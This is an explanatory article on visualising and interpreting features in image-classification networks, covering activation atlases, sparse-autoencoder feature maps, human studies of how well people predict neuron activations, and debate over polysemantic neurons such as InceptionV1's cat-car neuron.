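There is no correct number of groups. Collins and colleagues tried several on photographs of a gymnast, using the deepest convolutional layer of the classifier VGG-19. One group covered most of her body. Two groups separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and adding a fourth picked out the beam. A viewer who saw only the two-group version might conclude that the network doesn't distinguish arms from legs.

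The maps are also coarse. Collins and colleagues compared the single-group map with outlines of the main object for five sets of photographs. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was between 41% and 65%.

### Why one photograph's groups don't fit another

*Building Blocks* calculates a new set of groups for every photograph and warns against reusing them. Suppose the next photograph shown to the invented layer contains a leather handbag that excites only the ear channel, giving (4, 0, 0) at one position. The closest match using the old groups is 1.6 of group 1, or (3.2, 1.6, 0). The display would show a snout that isn't there, because group 1 combines ears and snouts, which always occurred together in the photograph of the dog.

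Suppose the layer has a fourth channel, for wheels, and the next photograph shows a car. The wheel channel did not activate for the dog, so it has no share in either group, and a wheel activation of 8 would leave both maps blank.

Fitting new groups for each photograph avoids these errors but makes photographs hard to compare, since "group 1" means something different in each. Collins and colleagues avoid this problem by stacking the rows of several photographs into one matrix, so that each group has one picture and a separate map for each photograph. This worked with as few as five photographs, and also for pyramids and the Taj Mahal, which aren't among the classes the network had learned.

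*CRAFT* (2022) fits the groups to crops from a whole collection of images, then keeps **W** fixed and calculates only the strengths for a new image. Serre Lab's *LENS Project*, a website that builds on this work, has a page of a ResNet50's concepts for each ImageNet class. Each concept has an importance score beside it, and a score of 30% means that the concept supplies 30% of the summed logits for the images assigned to that class. Groups like these can be reused only for images similar to the ones that produced them.

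### The activation atlas

All of these displays begin with one photograph or a small set. Carter and colleagues wanted an overview of everything a layer represents, and in 2019 they introduced the activation atlas:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network.
2. Keep the activation vector at one randomly chosen position in each, avoiding the edges.
3. Use a projection method such as UMAP to place the million vectors on a flat map, with similar vectors close together.
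4. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
5. Make an optimised picture for each average, and label it with the class it supports most.

The program can also scale each cell by the number of vectors in it. In the atlas of layer mixed4c, the pictures change from animal heads in one corner to fur, then legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. Text, people and fruit have separate regions. Comparing layers shows how concepts combine. Sand and water appear separately in mixed4c, where both support the class "sandbar", but together in one picture in the later layer mixed5b.

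The most useful findings came from comparing two classes. One of the pictures that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" showed a round, shiny, metallic object that supported "steam locomotive" most of all. The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. In a similar comparison, a detector for the red stitching on a baseball also responded to the teeth and pink mouth of a great white shark.

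Carter and colleagues tested the shark idea by pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The top classification changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They also tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches produced the intended class about 40% of the time, and about 50% when the team chose the best corner and size. To check that the effect didn't come from simply covering part of the animal, they tried patches of random noise as well.

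This is better evidence than an appealing picture, because the atlas suggested a mistake nobody had been looking for and tests on real photographs confirmed it. But the team picked promising comparisons in a single network, and not every comparison yields a working patch.

### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can only show what its sample contains. Its pictures of people all have much the same skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs. Small or rare things are also easy to miss. Something that appears in 1% of photographs and occupies one of the 196 positions will appear only about 50 times in a sample of a million vectors.

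Averaging may then hide those 50 vectors. If a cell contains 990 drooping ears and 10 handbags, the ears make up 99% of the average, so its picture hides the handbags, much as a grid of top examples does. An average can also lie between two kinds of input and match neither, so its picture may show a blend that no photograph produced. A finer grid makes this less likely but gives the reader more cells to inspect.

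Hamblin and colleagues adapted the method to a single feature. Their atlas maps the different ways in which images excite or inhibit that feature. As a partial check, they run every finished picture back through the network and colour its border according to the feature's activation, so the viewer can see how the picture affects the feature.

The layout can mislead because UMAP and t-SNE, a similar method, are designed to keep neighbours together but distort larger distances. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) criticises analysts who treat the gaps between clusters as real distances. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that t-SNE can make groups look more distinct than they are, and reviews evidence that it can hide real groups.

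Repeating the projection can expose unreliable clusters, but not always. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), clusters change from run to run in some datasets, while in others the layout is extremely stable even though it is fitting noise.

These problems affect some of the atlas's findings more than others. Carter and colleagues saw vague blobs in mixed4a become well-defined "peninsulas" by mixed4e, and took this as a sign that the network was refining its concepts. Part of that change could come from the projection, so measuring distances between the original vectors would be a better test. The baseball result doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on how the network classified the altered photographs.

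Atlases are also hard to compare. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, and Carter and colleagues could learn little from looking at the atlases of two slightly different models.

### From activations to reusable features

Recent maps tend to plot the components of activation vectors instead of the whole vectors. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,000 features on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. They describe NMF and SAEs as two forms of dictionary learning. For a display, the main difference is that the SAE's features are learned from 1.4 million images and keep the same meaning in every photograph, so nobody has to fit new groups for each one.

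DINOv2 represents an image with 261 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 200,448 numbers. With eight active features per token, the SAE describes the same image with about 2,100 feature activations. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that an atlas puts each activation vector in a single cell without showing what the vector is made of. The SAE's eight named features per token recover some of that information.

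The Kempner Institute's *DinoVision* (2025) shows all 32,000 features as points on an interactive map. Larger points mark features that fire more often and more strongly, and UMAP places similar features close together. Clicking on a point opens real images that activate the feature, with a heat map over each one. The display combines an atlas's layout with dataset examples and the channel view's heat maps, and uses no optimised pictures.

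Lines on the map join features that often fire together, which the layout alone doesn't show. Fel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between how similar two features' directions are and how often the features occur together, so neighbours on the map don't necessarily appear in the same photographs.

The heat maps can also mislead. For classes such as "rabbit", one of the three most important features fires almost everywhere except on the rabbit. The feature still depends on the rabbit, because it stopped firing when Fel and colleagues masked the animal. From the heat map alone, a reader would probably take it for a background detector. Hundreds of other features fire only on four extra tokens that belong to no part of the image. They respond to things like lighting or motion blur, and *DinoVision* shows their activations below the picture.

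A map of features is only worth learning if the features stay the same when the SAE is retrained, and ordinary SAEs can produce different features each time. Fel and colleagues therefore used the method from *Archetypal SAE* (2025), which makes the results more repeatable by restricting every feature's direction to a weighted average of real activations. Some of the features are very specific, such as one that fires on barbers but not on their customers.

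Standard SAEs may still split one object into several patchy features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) tested a version that takes the spatial arrangement of patches into account. On DINOv2, its maps were much closer to the spatial pattern of labelled objects than those of standard SAEs. Like standard SAEs, NMF ignores the arrangement of positions, since shuffling the rows of **A** doesn't change the groups.

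### Arranging neurons by meaning

Neurons can also be placed on a map. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collected about 30 top examples for each neuron in a late layer of a ResNet50. They cropped each example to the relevant part, used a version of CLIP to turn each crop into a vector, and averaged the vectors for each neuron. Neurons whose examples have similar CLIP vectors therefore end up close together, whatever their weights.

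Because CLIP also handles text, a user can type "watermark" and find the neurons that respond to text laid over images. The map showed over a hundred neurons related to dogs, but none that matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford.

For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues found that the network relied on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. They generated images that contained all three but no ox, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of these images. Like the baseball test, this uses the network's output to confirm an association seen in the display.

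The map has the same weaknesses as the examples it is built from. The invented ear-and-handbag channel would sit among the ears, because its strongest examples contain no handbags. Channels that CLIP places close together also may not play the same role in the network. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish have similar meanings, but a classifier that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently.

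Similar maps exist for language models, with written explanations instead of example images. *ConceptViz* (2025) marks a user's query with a red pin on a map of SAE features and merges crowded points into hexagons. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) arranges explanations in a hierarchy, so users can zoom from broad themes to single features. Yan and colleagues condense the display even further by sorting the features of their image-and-text model into 64 clusters according to the wording of their labels. A mislabelled feature would end up in the wrong cluster, and someone browsing only the clusters could not tell.

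## How well people can predict a neuron from its pictures

All the displays described so far are based on the assumption that people learn what a neuron responds to by looking at its pictures. Researchers can test this by showing people the pictures and asking them to predict the neuron's response to new images.

### The two-image test

In the usual version of the test, a person sees two new photographs, called query images, and guesses which one activates the unit more. Reference pictures on one side activate the unit strongly, and those on the other side activate it as little as possible. If the strong references all contain drooping ears and the weak ones show vehicles, the better guess is a basset hound rather than a bus. The unit is usually a whole channel, with its activation averaged over all positions.

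Someone who guesses is right 50% of the time, so a score of 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the pictures reveal the answer in a share k of the trials, and the person guesses in the rest:

score = k + (1 − k) × 0.5

A score of 75% then means that k is 0.5, so the pictures settled only half of the trials.

### Photographs against optimised images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues gave this test to 10 people familiar with image networks, using 45 channels of InceptionV1. The references were nine strong and nine weak images, either all made with the 2017 recipe or all photographs. In a third condition, there were no references. The query images were always photographs. The team chose them from the extremes of each channel's range to find out the best that people could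 do.

People chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. With only the query images and no references, they did little better than chance.

A second experiment tested 10 experts and 13 lay participants. The lay participants were told only that a computer program had "favourite" images and that they should pick another favourite. The two groups' scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs. A study this small could miss a modest difference, but the result suggests that people can interpret these pictures without technical training.

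The first experiment also addressed the common suspicion that researchers show only their clearest neurons in published galleries. Nine of the 45 channels were hand-picked for clarity, and people did slightly better on them. The difference wasn't significant for either kind of picture alone, but it was significant when Borowski and colleagues pooled the two (p = 0.035).

Individual channels varied much more. For one channel in layer mixed4d, only four of the ten people chose correctly with optimised images, but nine did with photographs. The reverse was true for a channel in mixed5b. The easiest channels had pictures of clear object parts or shapes, while the hardest had pictures that varied widely or showed nothing people could name. Photographs are therefore the better choice if there is room for only one kind of picture, but some channels are clear only in optimised images.

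### One picture or eighteen

The second experiment also compared layouts. Participants saw either one or nine strong references, with or without the same number of weak ones. The table shows the smallest and largest layouts.

| References | Photographs | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| One strong | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |

People predicted more accurately from photographs than from optimised images in all four layouts. The extra pictures raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for photographs and 8 for optimised images.

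These results matter for the semantic dictionary in *Building Blocks*, which shows one optimised image per channel for the same network. People scored 64% with that layout, so by the formula above they could work out the answer from the picture in 28% of trials. With one photograph they would have done so in 46%, and with eighteen photographs in 82%. Unlike the participants, people using a dictionary already have the photograph in front of them and can compare a channel's picture with its neighbours. Still, they can learn little from a single optimised image about how the channel will respond to the next photograph. A display could keep its small pictures and open a grid of real examples, both strong and weak, when someone clicks on one.

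### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

Photographs may work well in this test because the query images are photographs too. Two photographs of spaniels on lawns have similar lighting, colours and backgrounds, so people could match them without knowing which part excites the channel.

Borowski and colleagues reply that a fair test has to use natural images, because people mainly want to know how a network behaves on them. They add that advocates of optimised images claim these can show more precisely what a unit responds to because they aren't limited to natural images. If so, that precision should help people predict responses to photographs, but it didn't in this test.

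The first reply is convincing for anyone who uses a display to explain photographs. The second doesn't quite settle the matter, because precision may not help much when matching overall appearance is enough. The optimised images also activated the channel about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, a level it never reaches in normal use. When the team stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled anything.

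### Covering part of a photograph

A follow-up study used two copies of the same photograph so that participants could not rely on overall appearance. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered a different part of each copy with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels and asked participants to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit responds to a dog's head, for example, they should pick the copy in which the square covers the lawn.

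The team started with photographs that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1. They covered part of each photograph with a square, tried every position, and used the two that left the highest and lowest activation. This tests the main claim made for optimised images. Someone who has learned from them that a unit responds to birds rather than branches should be able to say which square will lower the activation more.

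The experiment had five conditions, each with 50 people recruited online. One group saw no references, and the others saw nine pictures of one of these kinds:

- optimised images
- photographs
- five photographs and four optimised images
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch

People scored 60% without references, 67% with optimised images and 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of reference, so no kind was better than the rest. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

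The 60% score shows that people can guess quite well from the photograph alone. Someone who always picked the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored 63%, as would someone who always picked the copy whose square hides the plainer area. If the formula uses 60% instead of 50%, a score of 67% means that the optimised images determined the answer in about one trial in six.

Part of the difficulty comes from the task. A large square can cover more than the feature that matters, and in some test photographs the activation was nearly the same for both positions of the square. People did better when the difference was larger. But all the groups saw the same test photographs, so this can't explain why optimised images helped no more than ordinary ones. Ordinary images also lost their earlier advantage, which suggests that some of it came from people matching images by overall appearance.

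### Do larger networks have clearer units?

InceptionV1 has 6.8 million parameters, which is small by later standards. There were reasons to hope that larger networks would be easier to interpret. They have more units, so they might have less need to represent several patterns in one unit, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the two-image test on nine networks with up to 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from over 1,900 people. After strict attention checks, 76,000 responses remained, with about 30 people judging each unit.

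With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, were somewhat harder. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85% but didn't predict how easy their units were to interpret. Scores varied much more between units of the same network than between networks.

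Photographs helped people predict neurons better than optimised images did in every network where the team tested both. The team didn't test optimised images on the vision transformers because they had no method they trusted for making them. People did much better with optimised images from a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with those from the ordinary version, but photographs were still far more helpful.

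The pictures came from the 2017 method, so newer methods such as VITAL may do better. Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL's pictures with different trials, so their result can't be compared directly with the ones here.

### A score that needs no people

Testing people on each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) made an earlier attempt to automate the test by replacing the participants with a measure of how similar two images look, but the results matched people's answers only in the early layers of ResNet50.

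Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a better similarity measure called DreamSim, whose developers had adjusted it to match human judgements. For each query image **q**, the program calculates

Δ(**q**) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

It then estimates the probability of a correct choice from the strongly activating query **q⁺** and the weakly activating query **q⁻**:

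p = σ(α[Δ(**q⁺**) − Δ(**q⁻**)])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how quickly p moves away from 0.5. Suppose a basset hound has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so its Δ is 0.3. A bus has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, so its Δ is −0.1. The two Δs differ by 0.4, and if α is 5, p is σ(2), or about 88%. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

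The scores matched the human results well, with a correlation of 0.98 across the networks in the 2023 study and 0.80 across individual units. Each unit's human score rests on only about 30 answers, so even a perfect method could have reached only about 0.82 across units.

The team then used the program to choose units that people hadn't yet judged. They took the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and tested them on 236 new participants. The program predicted average scores of 99% for the easy units and about 60% for the hard ones, and the participants' scores were close to both predictions.

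Because the scoring needed no paid participants, the team could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The best units were about equally clear in every network. Networks differed mainly in how many units scored little better than chance, so a network with a low average can still have many readable units.

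The same trade-off appeared while a single network was learning. A ResNet-50's average score rose to about 0.93 after its first pass through the training photographs, then fell as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, the units become harder to describe partly because they detect more complicated things.

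### The category shortcut

People can pass the two-image test without knowing what a unit detects. Suppose a unit responds to fish scales. Its strong references will mostly show fish, and its weak references might all show dogs. If one query image shows a fish and the other a dog, people can match the animals without noticing the scales. They can even ignore the strong references and rule out the dog because the weak references all show dogs.

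Some participants in the first study had described this strategy, telling Borowski and colleagues that the choice was trivial whenever they could identify the weakly activating query. The researchers also said they were often surprised when people got the right answer and couldn't explain how they had done it.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tried to block the shortcut in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026). They looked up the ImageNet categories of a unit's strong references, then searched its 400 least activating photographs for nine from the same categories. If there weren't enough, they used broader categories, such as dogs in general instead of a single breed. The fish-scale unit's weak references would then also show fish, or at least something closer to fish than dogs are.

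With this control, the average score for neurons in ResNet50 was 76.2%, compared with 78.8% without it. The drop is small, and the two figures come from different groups of people. But Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and found that the control had only partly worked, so the drop may understate the effect of the shortcut.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later measured more directly how well people do by elimination. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs show almost nothing about what excites the unit, so people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

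This undermines comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 above the one for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But subtraction is a crude correction, because a network with a higher baseline has less room to improve. If each network's baseline replaces 0.5 in the formula, k is about 57% for both. The safest conclusion is that the original three-point lead doesn't show which network is clearer.

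The advantage of photographs over optimised images is better supported. People did better with photographs, by 73% to 64%, even when they saw a single strong reference and had no weak ones to help them rule out answers. Elimination may well be easier with weak photographs than with weak optimised images, which would exaggerate the larger gap between 91% and 72%.

The automated score has the same problem as the human test, because it uses the same kind of references and compares a query with both sets. Pictures of fish resemble each other, so the shortcut can raise an image-similarity program's score as much as a person's.

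For someone designing a display, the shortcut is another reason to include near misses: fish with hidden scales would be more informative than dogs.

### Neurons against learned directions

The main purpose of that first study was to find out whether people understand neurons better or worse than the directions that dictionary learning finds. Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 of them passed the checks. Each person judged either neurons or directions.

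The team matched each neuron with a direction. They applied CRAFT, which relies on matrix factorisation, to the layer's activations on the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most. This gave them ten directions, and they kept the one that was most often the strongest. For the invented ear-and-handbag channel, this would probably be a direction for ears.

| Network and test | Neurons | Directions |
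|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with category control | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with category control | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with directions than with neurons in all three experiments. For ResNet50, the difference was 4.7 points without the control and 8.9 with it. Directions also became clearer in deeper layers, while neurons showed no reliable trend. The directions affected the networks' classifications at least as much as the neurons did, so their clarity wasn't merely a result of being unimportant.

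In the table, ResNet50 is about as easy to read as VGG16 when judged by its neurons, but clearly easier when judged by its directions. This can happen if ResNet50 spreads each pattern over more neurons. A single neuron would then respond to several patterns, so its top photographs would look confusing even though each pattern is clear by itself.

Colin and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring how close each direction **d** comes to a single neuron:

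alignment = (√p − ‖**d**‖₁ / ‖**d**‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here p is the number of neurons in the layer, ‖**d**‖₁ is the sum of the direction's weights (none of which is negative), and ‖**d**‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four neurons, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 because it uses a single neuron, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0 because it uses all four equally. For (3, 4, 0, 0), ‖**d**‖₁ is 7 and ‖**d**‖₂ is 5, so the score is 2 − 7/5 = 0.6.

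The average alignment was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. Testing single neurons therefore puts ResNet50 at a greater disadvantage, which fits its larger gain from switching to directions. But the difference is small, and two networks are too few to establish a general rule.

Learned directions fare less well on the automated score. In a first exploratory analysis, Zimmermann and colleagues compared a layer of an image network with two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference. The two studies found directions in different ways, and only one tested people. The human results are better evidence, but they cover one direction per neuron, chosen because it was prominent in that neuron's own top photographs, so they don't show that every direction in a large dictionary is equally clear.

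### Less extreme photographs

Nearly all of these scores come from query images at the very top and bottom of a unit's activation range. Someone reading a display usually has an ordinary photograph, which seldom produces such extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not hold for images with less extreme activations.

The 2023 study tested this with ResNet-50 and a version of it trained by the CLIP method. The references stayed the same, but the query images came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the extreme. The 99th percentile is still high, but about 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs lie above it. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell steeply with photographs as references and was close to chance with optimised images. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably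 easy in the harder trials.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. It would be unfair if a unit's activations formed two separate peaks, with one kind of image at the top and another lower down, because the references would then show one kind and the queries the other. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they expected the unit to respond to the same things at both levels of activation.

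A smooth curve doesn't guarantee this. For the ear-and-handbag channel, the number of photographs rises steadily from the top band to the bottom one, yet handbags appear only from the third band down. Here the harder test reveals a real gap in what people can learn from the references.

The test may also be too hard for units that rarely fire. The same channel responds to only 1% of photographs, so a photograph at its 99th percentile would barely activate it, and one at its 95th wouldn't activate it at all. No set of pictures could help people much in predicting where the 95th-percentile photograph ranks. The drop in accuracy probably combines both effects, and the experiment can't separate them.

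It also leaves open whether better references would help. In the harder trials, the references were still only the photographs that activated the neuron most and least. Examples from the whole activation range might have prepared people for less extreme queries.

### Pointing and describing

The category shortcut shows that people can predict a unit's response without understanding the unit. Borowski and colleagues had already described prediction as only one way to measure how informative a picture is. The 2023 study defends the test as closely resembling what researchers do when they look at a unit's top images and form an idea of what it detects. That description is fair, but it means the test can share the weaknesses of that practice.

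*Capability ≠ Interpretability* therefore replaces the choice between two images with tasks that people can't solve by ruling out an option. The units were features from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. For each feature, people saw a MACO picture, the nine photographs that activate it most, and heat maps showing where it fires. Some people then clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. Others wrote a short description of the feature.

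A click on the strongest spot in the new photograph's heat map scores 100, a click on the weakest scores 0, and a click where the value equals the map's average scores 50. This makes scores comparable between features that fire in one small area and features that fire almost everywhere. A language model measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

The results come from 377 people and about 13,400 responses. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs, while the other four are general-purpose models.

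| Network | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

All four general-purpose models did worse than ViT-B, which is the same size. The networks ranked similarly on the two tasks, with a correlation of about 0.8, though six networks is a small sample for this comparison. The heat maps only estimate where a feature fires, but the networks kept roughly the same order when Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a different attribution method.

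People were most confident about DINOv2, the network whose features they located least accurately and described least consistently. In the 2023 study, people's confident answers were correct more often than their less confident ones for almost every network when they worked from photographs, but for at most two networks when they worked from optimised images.

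## When one neuron's pictures show unrelated things

InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Someone browsing the network might first see it in a semantic dictionary for a photograph of a parked car with no cat in it, where a cat's face appears between a wheel and a windscreen with a tall bar beside it. The neuron's own grid doesn't resolve the confusion, because some of its pictures show eyes and whiskers, others furry legs, and others a shiny bonnet.

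Olah and colleagues concluded in *Zoom In* that the neuron was not responding to anything cats and cars have in common. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, and AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, uses it as an example too. In October 2026, one of the *Zoom In* researchers announced that they had misread the neuron, which started an argument about how many neurons are polysemantic.

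### What the mixture might be

If a neuron's pictures show a cat and a car, training may have made the neuron respond to several unrelated things. The cat and the car might instead share a property that the viewer hasn't noticed, or the neuron might have one main meaning and a few related ones. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes a neuron in CLIP that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. These inputs look nothing alike, but the connection between them is easy to see.

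Nine pictures rarely settle the matter, but the explanations differ in what they predict about images outside the grid.

| Explanation | What else should activate the neuron | What a display should show |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary mixture | Only more of the same things | One picture for each thing |
| Shared property | Any object with that property | Very different objects that have it |
| Main meaning with offshoots | Things related to the main meaning, often more weakly | A large main picture and smaller ones for the offshoots |

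### Getting varied pictures from the optimiser

Ordinary optimisation tends to produce much the same picture each time, so it can show the cat and never the car. *Feature Visualization* gets around this by optimising several images together and rewarding them for being different:

maximise Σₘ a(**x**ₘ) − μ Σₘ﹤ₙ cos(**g**ₘ, **g**ₙ)

Here **x**ₘ is the m-th image in the batch and a(**x**ₘ) is its activation. The list **g**ₘ summarises the image's textures and patterns. Its entry for each pair of channels in a layer is the product of their activations, summed over all positions, so it is large when the two channels fire in the same places. The cosine is 1 when two images have the same mixture of patterns and 0 when they have none in common. The second sum covers every pair of images, and μ (mu) sets the weight given to variety.

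With μ = 1, two nearly identical cat images that each produce an activation of 10 score 20 − 1 = 19. A cat image with an activation of 10 and a car image with an activation of 9.5 score 19.5 if they share no patterns. The optimiser therefore selects the mixed pair, although the car activates the neuron slightly less than a second cat would.

In the 2017 article, the varied batch for neuron 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars. However, the method rewards any difference between the images, so the optimiser can add details that have nothing to do with the neuron, such as stray eyes. A batch that looks varied is therefore weak evidence that the neuron responds to several unrelated things.

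Multifaceted feature visualisation, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced in 2016, gets its variety from real photographs instead:

1. Collect many images that activate the neuron strongly.
2. Record the network's activation vector for each image in a late layer.
3. Project the vectors onto a flat map and divide them into groups, for example ten.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each group into one blurry image.
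5. Start a separate optimisation from each of these averages.

For the output class "grocery store", this gives rows of fruit and vegetables from one starting point and a shop front from another. The user chooses the number of groups, so ten groups produce ten pictures even for a neuron with a single meaning. The method also can't show anything missing from the photographs it starts with. For the invented ear-and-handbag channel, the thousand images with the strongest activations would yield ten kinds of ear and no handbags, so the collection in step 1 also has to include images with moderate activations.

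### Splitting the examples

Sorting real examples into activation bands can help distinguish offshoots from a more even mixture. If cats and cars both appear in the top band, neither is obviously secondary. If one appears only in lower bands, it could be an offshoot, but it could also be an unrelated thing that activates the neuron less strongly. For example, the fact that activations for handbags stop at 6 doesn't show that handbags are an offshoot of drooping ears.

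Software can do the sorting by meaning too. NeuronScope (January 2026) is one system for splitting a neuron's examples automatically. For image networks, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score for how clearly a neuron's strongest examples fall into separate groups:

PSI = S × Q × D

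S measures how cleanly the examples form clusters, Q how well the clusters match labelled categories, and D how much the clusters differ in meaning, according to CLIP. Gupta and Kumar calibrate each part against what chance would produce. The score is the product of the three, so it is high only when all three are high. A neuron whose examples show three breeds of dog might score 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.06, while one whose examples show cats and cars might score 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5.

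A high score confirms that the pictures show different kinds of object, but it doesn't explain why one neuron responds to them all. CLIP would place cats and cars far apart whether training had combined them at random or the neuron responded to an outline they share. Methods that group examples by object name will tend to report a mixture whenever the pictures share some other property, such as an outline.

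### Superposition and the case for showing directions

Superposition has been the leading explanation for neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures of things. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account from 2023, illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts, with each concept represented by a different combination of the two neurons' activations.

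If the five concepts are directions spaced evenly around a circle, they are 72 degrees apart. If "car" is (1, 0), it uses only neuron A, and the next direction, "cat face", is (0.31, 0.95). A car then gives neuron A an activation of 1. A cat face and the concept on the other side of "car" each give it 0.31, and the remaining two concepts give it negative values. Neuron A's grid would show cars at the top, with cats and the other neighbouring concept further down. Which concepts end up next to "car" on the circle has little to do with what they mean, so there is little point in studying the grid for a common theme.

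The remedy is to make a picture for each direction instead of each neuron. To measure how active "cat face" is, a program takes the dot product of the activation vector with (0.31, 0.95). This gives 1 for a cat face and 0.31 for a car, and a threshold can remove the smaller value. In practice, a sparse autoencoder has to find the directions first. Autoencoders trained on InceptionV1 have split some of its polysemantic neurons into clearer features.

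If two concepts are active at once, their sum can resemble a third, so the scheme works best when most concepts are absent from most inputs. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) shows that unrelated features can also come to share a neuron by accident during training, even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### The V-shape

Nick Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of neural networks. On 15 October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers, including himself, misread the best-known evidence for superposition.

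*I Can See Everything* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage on the cat-car neuron. In it, Cammarata opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show, and saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

The new reading led to predictions about other images. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), the neuron also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train to the images it reacts to. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that a Dobermann's face and a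 snail's shell don't make it fire.

The pool table and the flames are the best evidence against the idea that the neuron arbitrarily combines cats with cars, because we wouldn't expect such a neuron to respond to either. A fox looks enough like a cat to fit that account too. The Dobermann, a near miss, shows that the neuron doesn't respond to animal faces in general.

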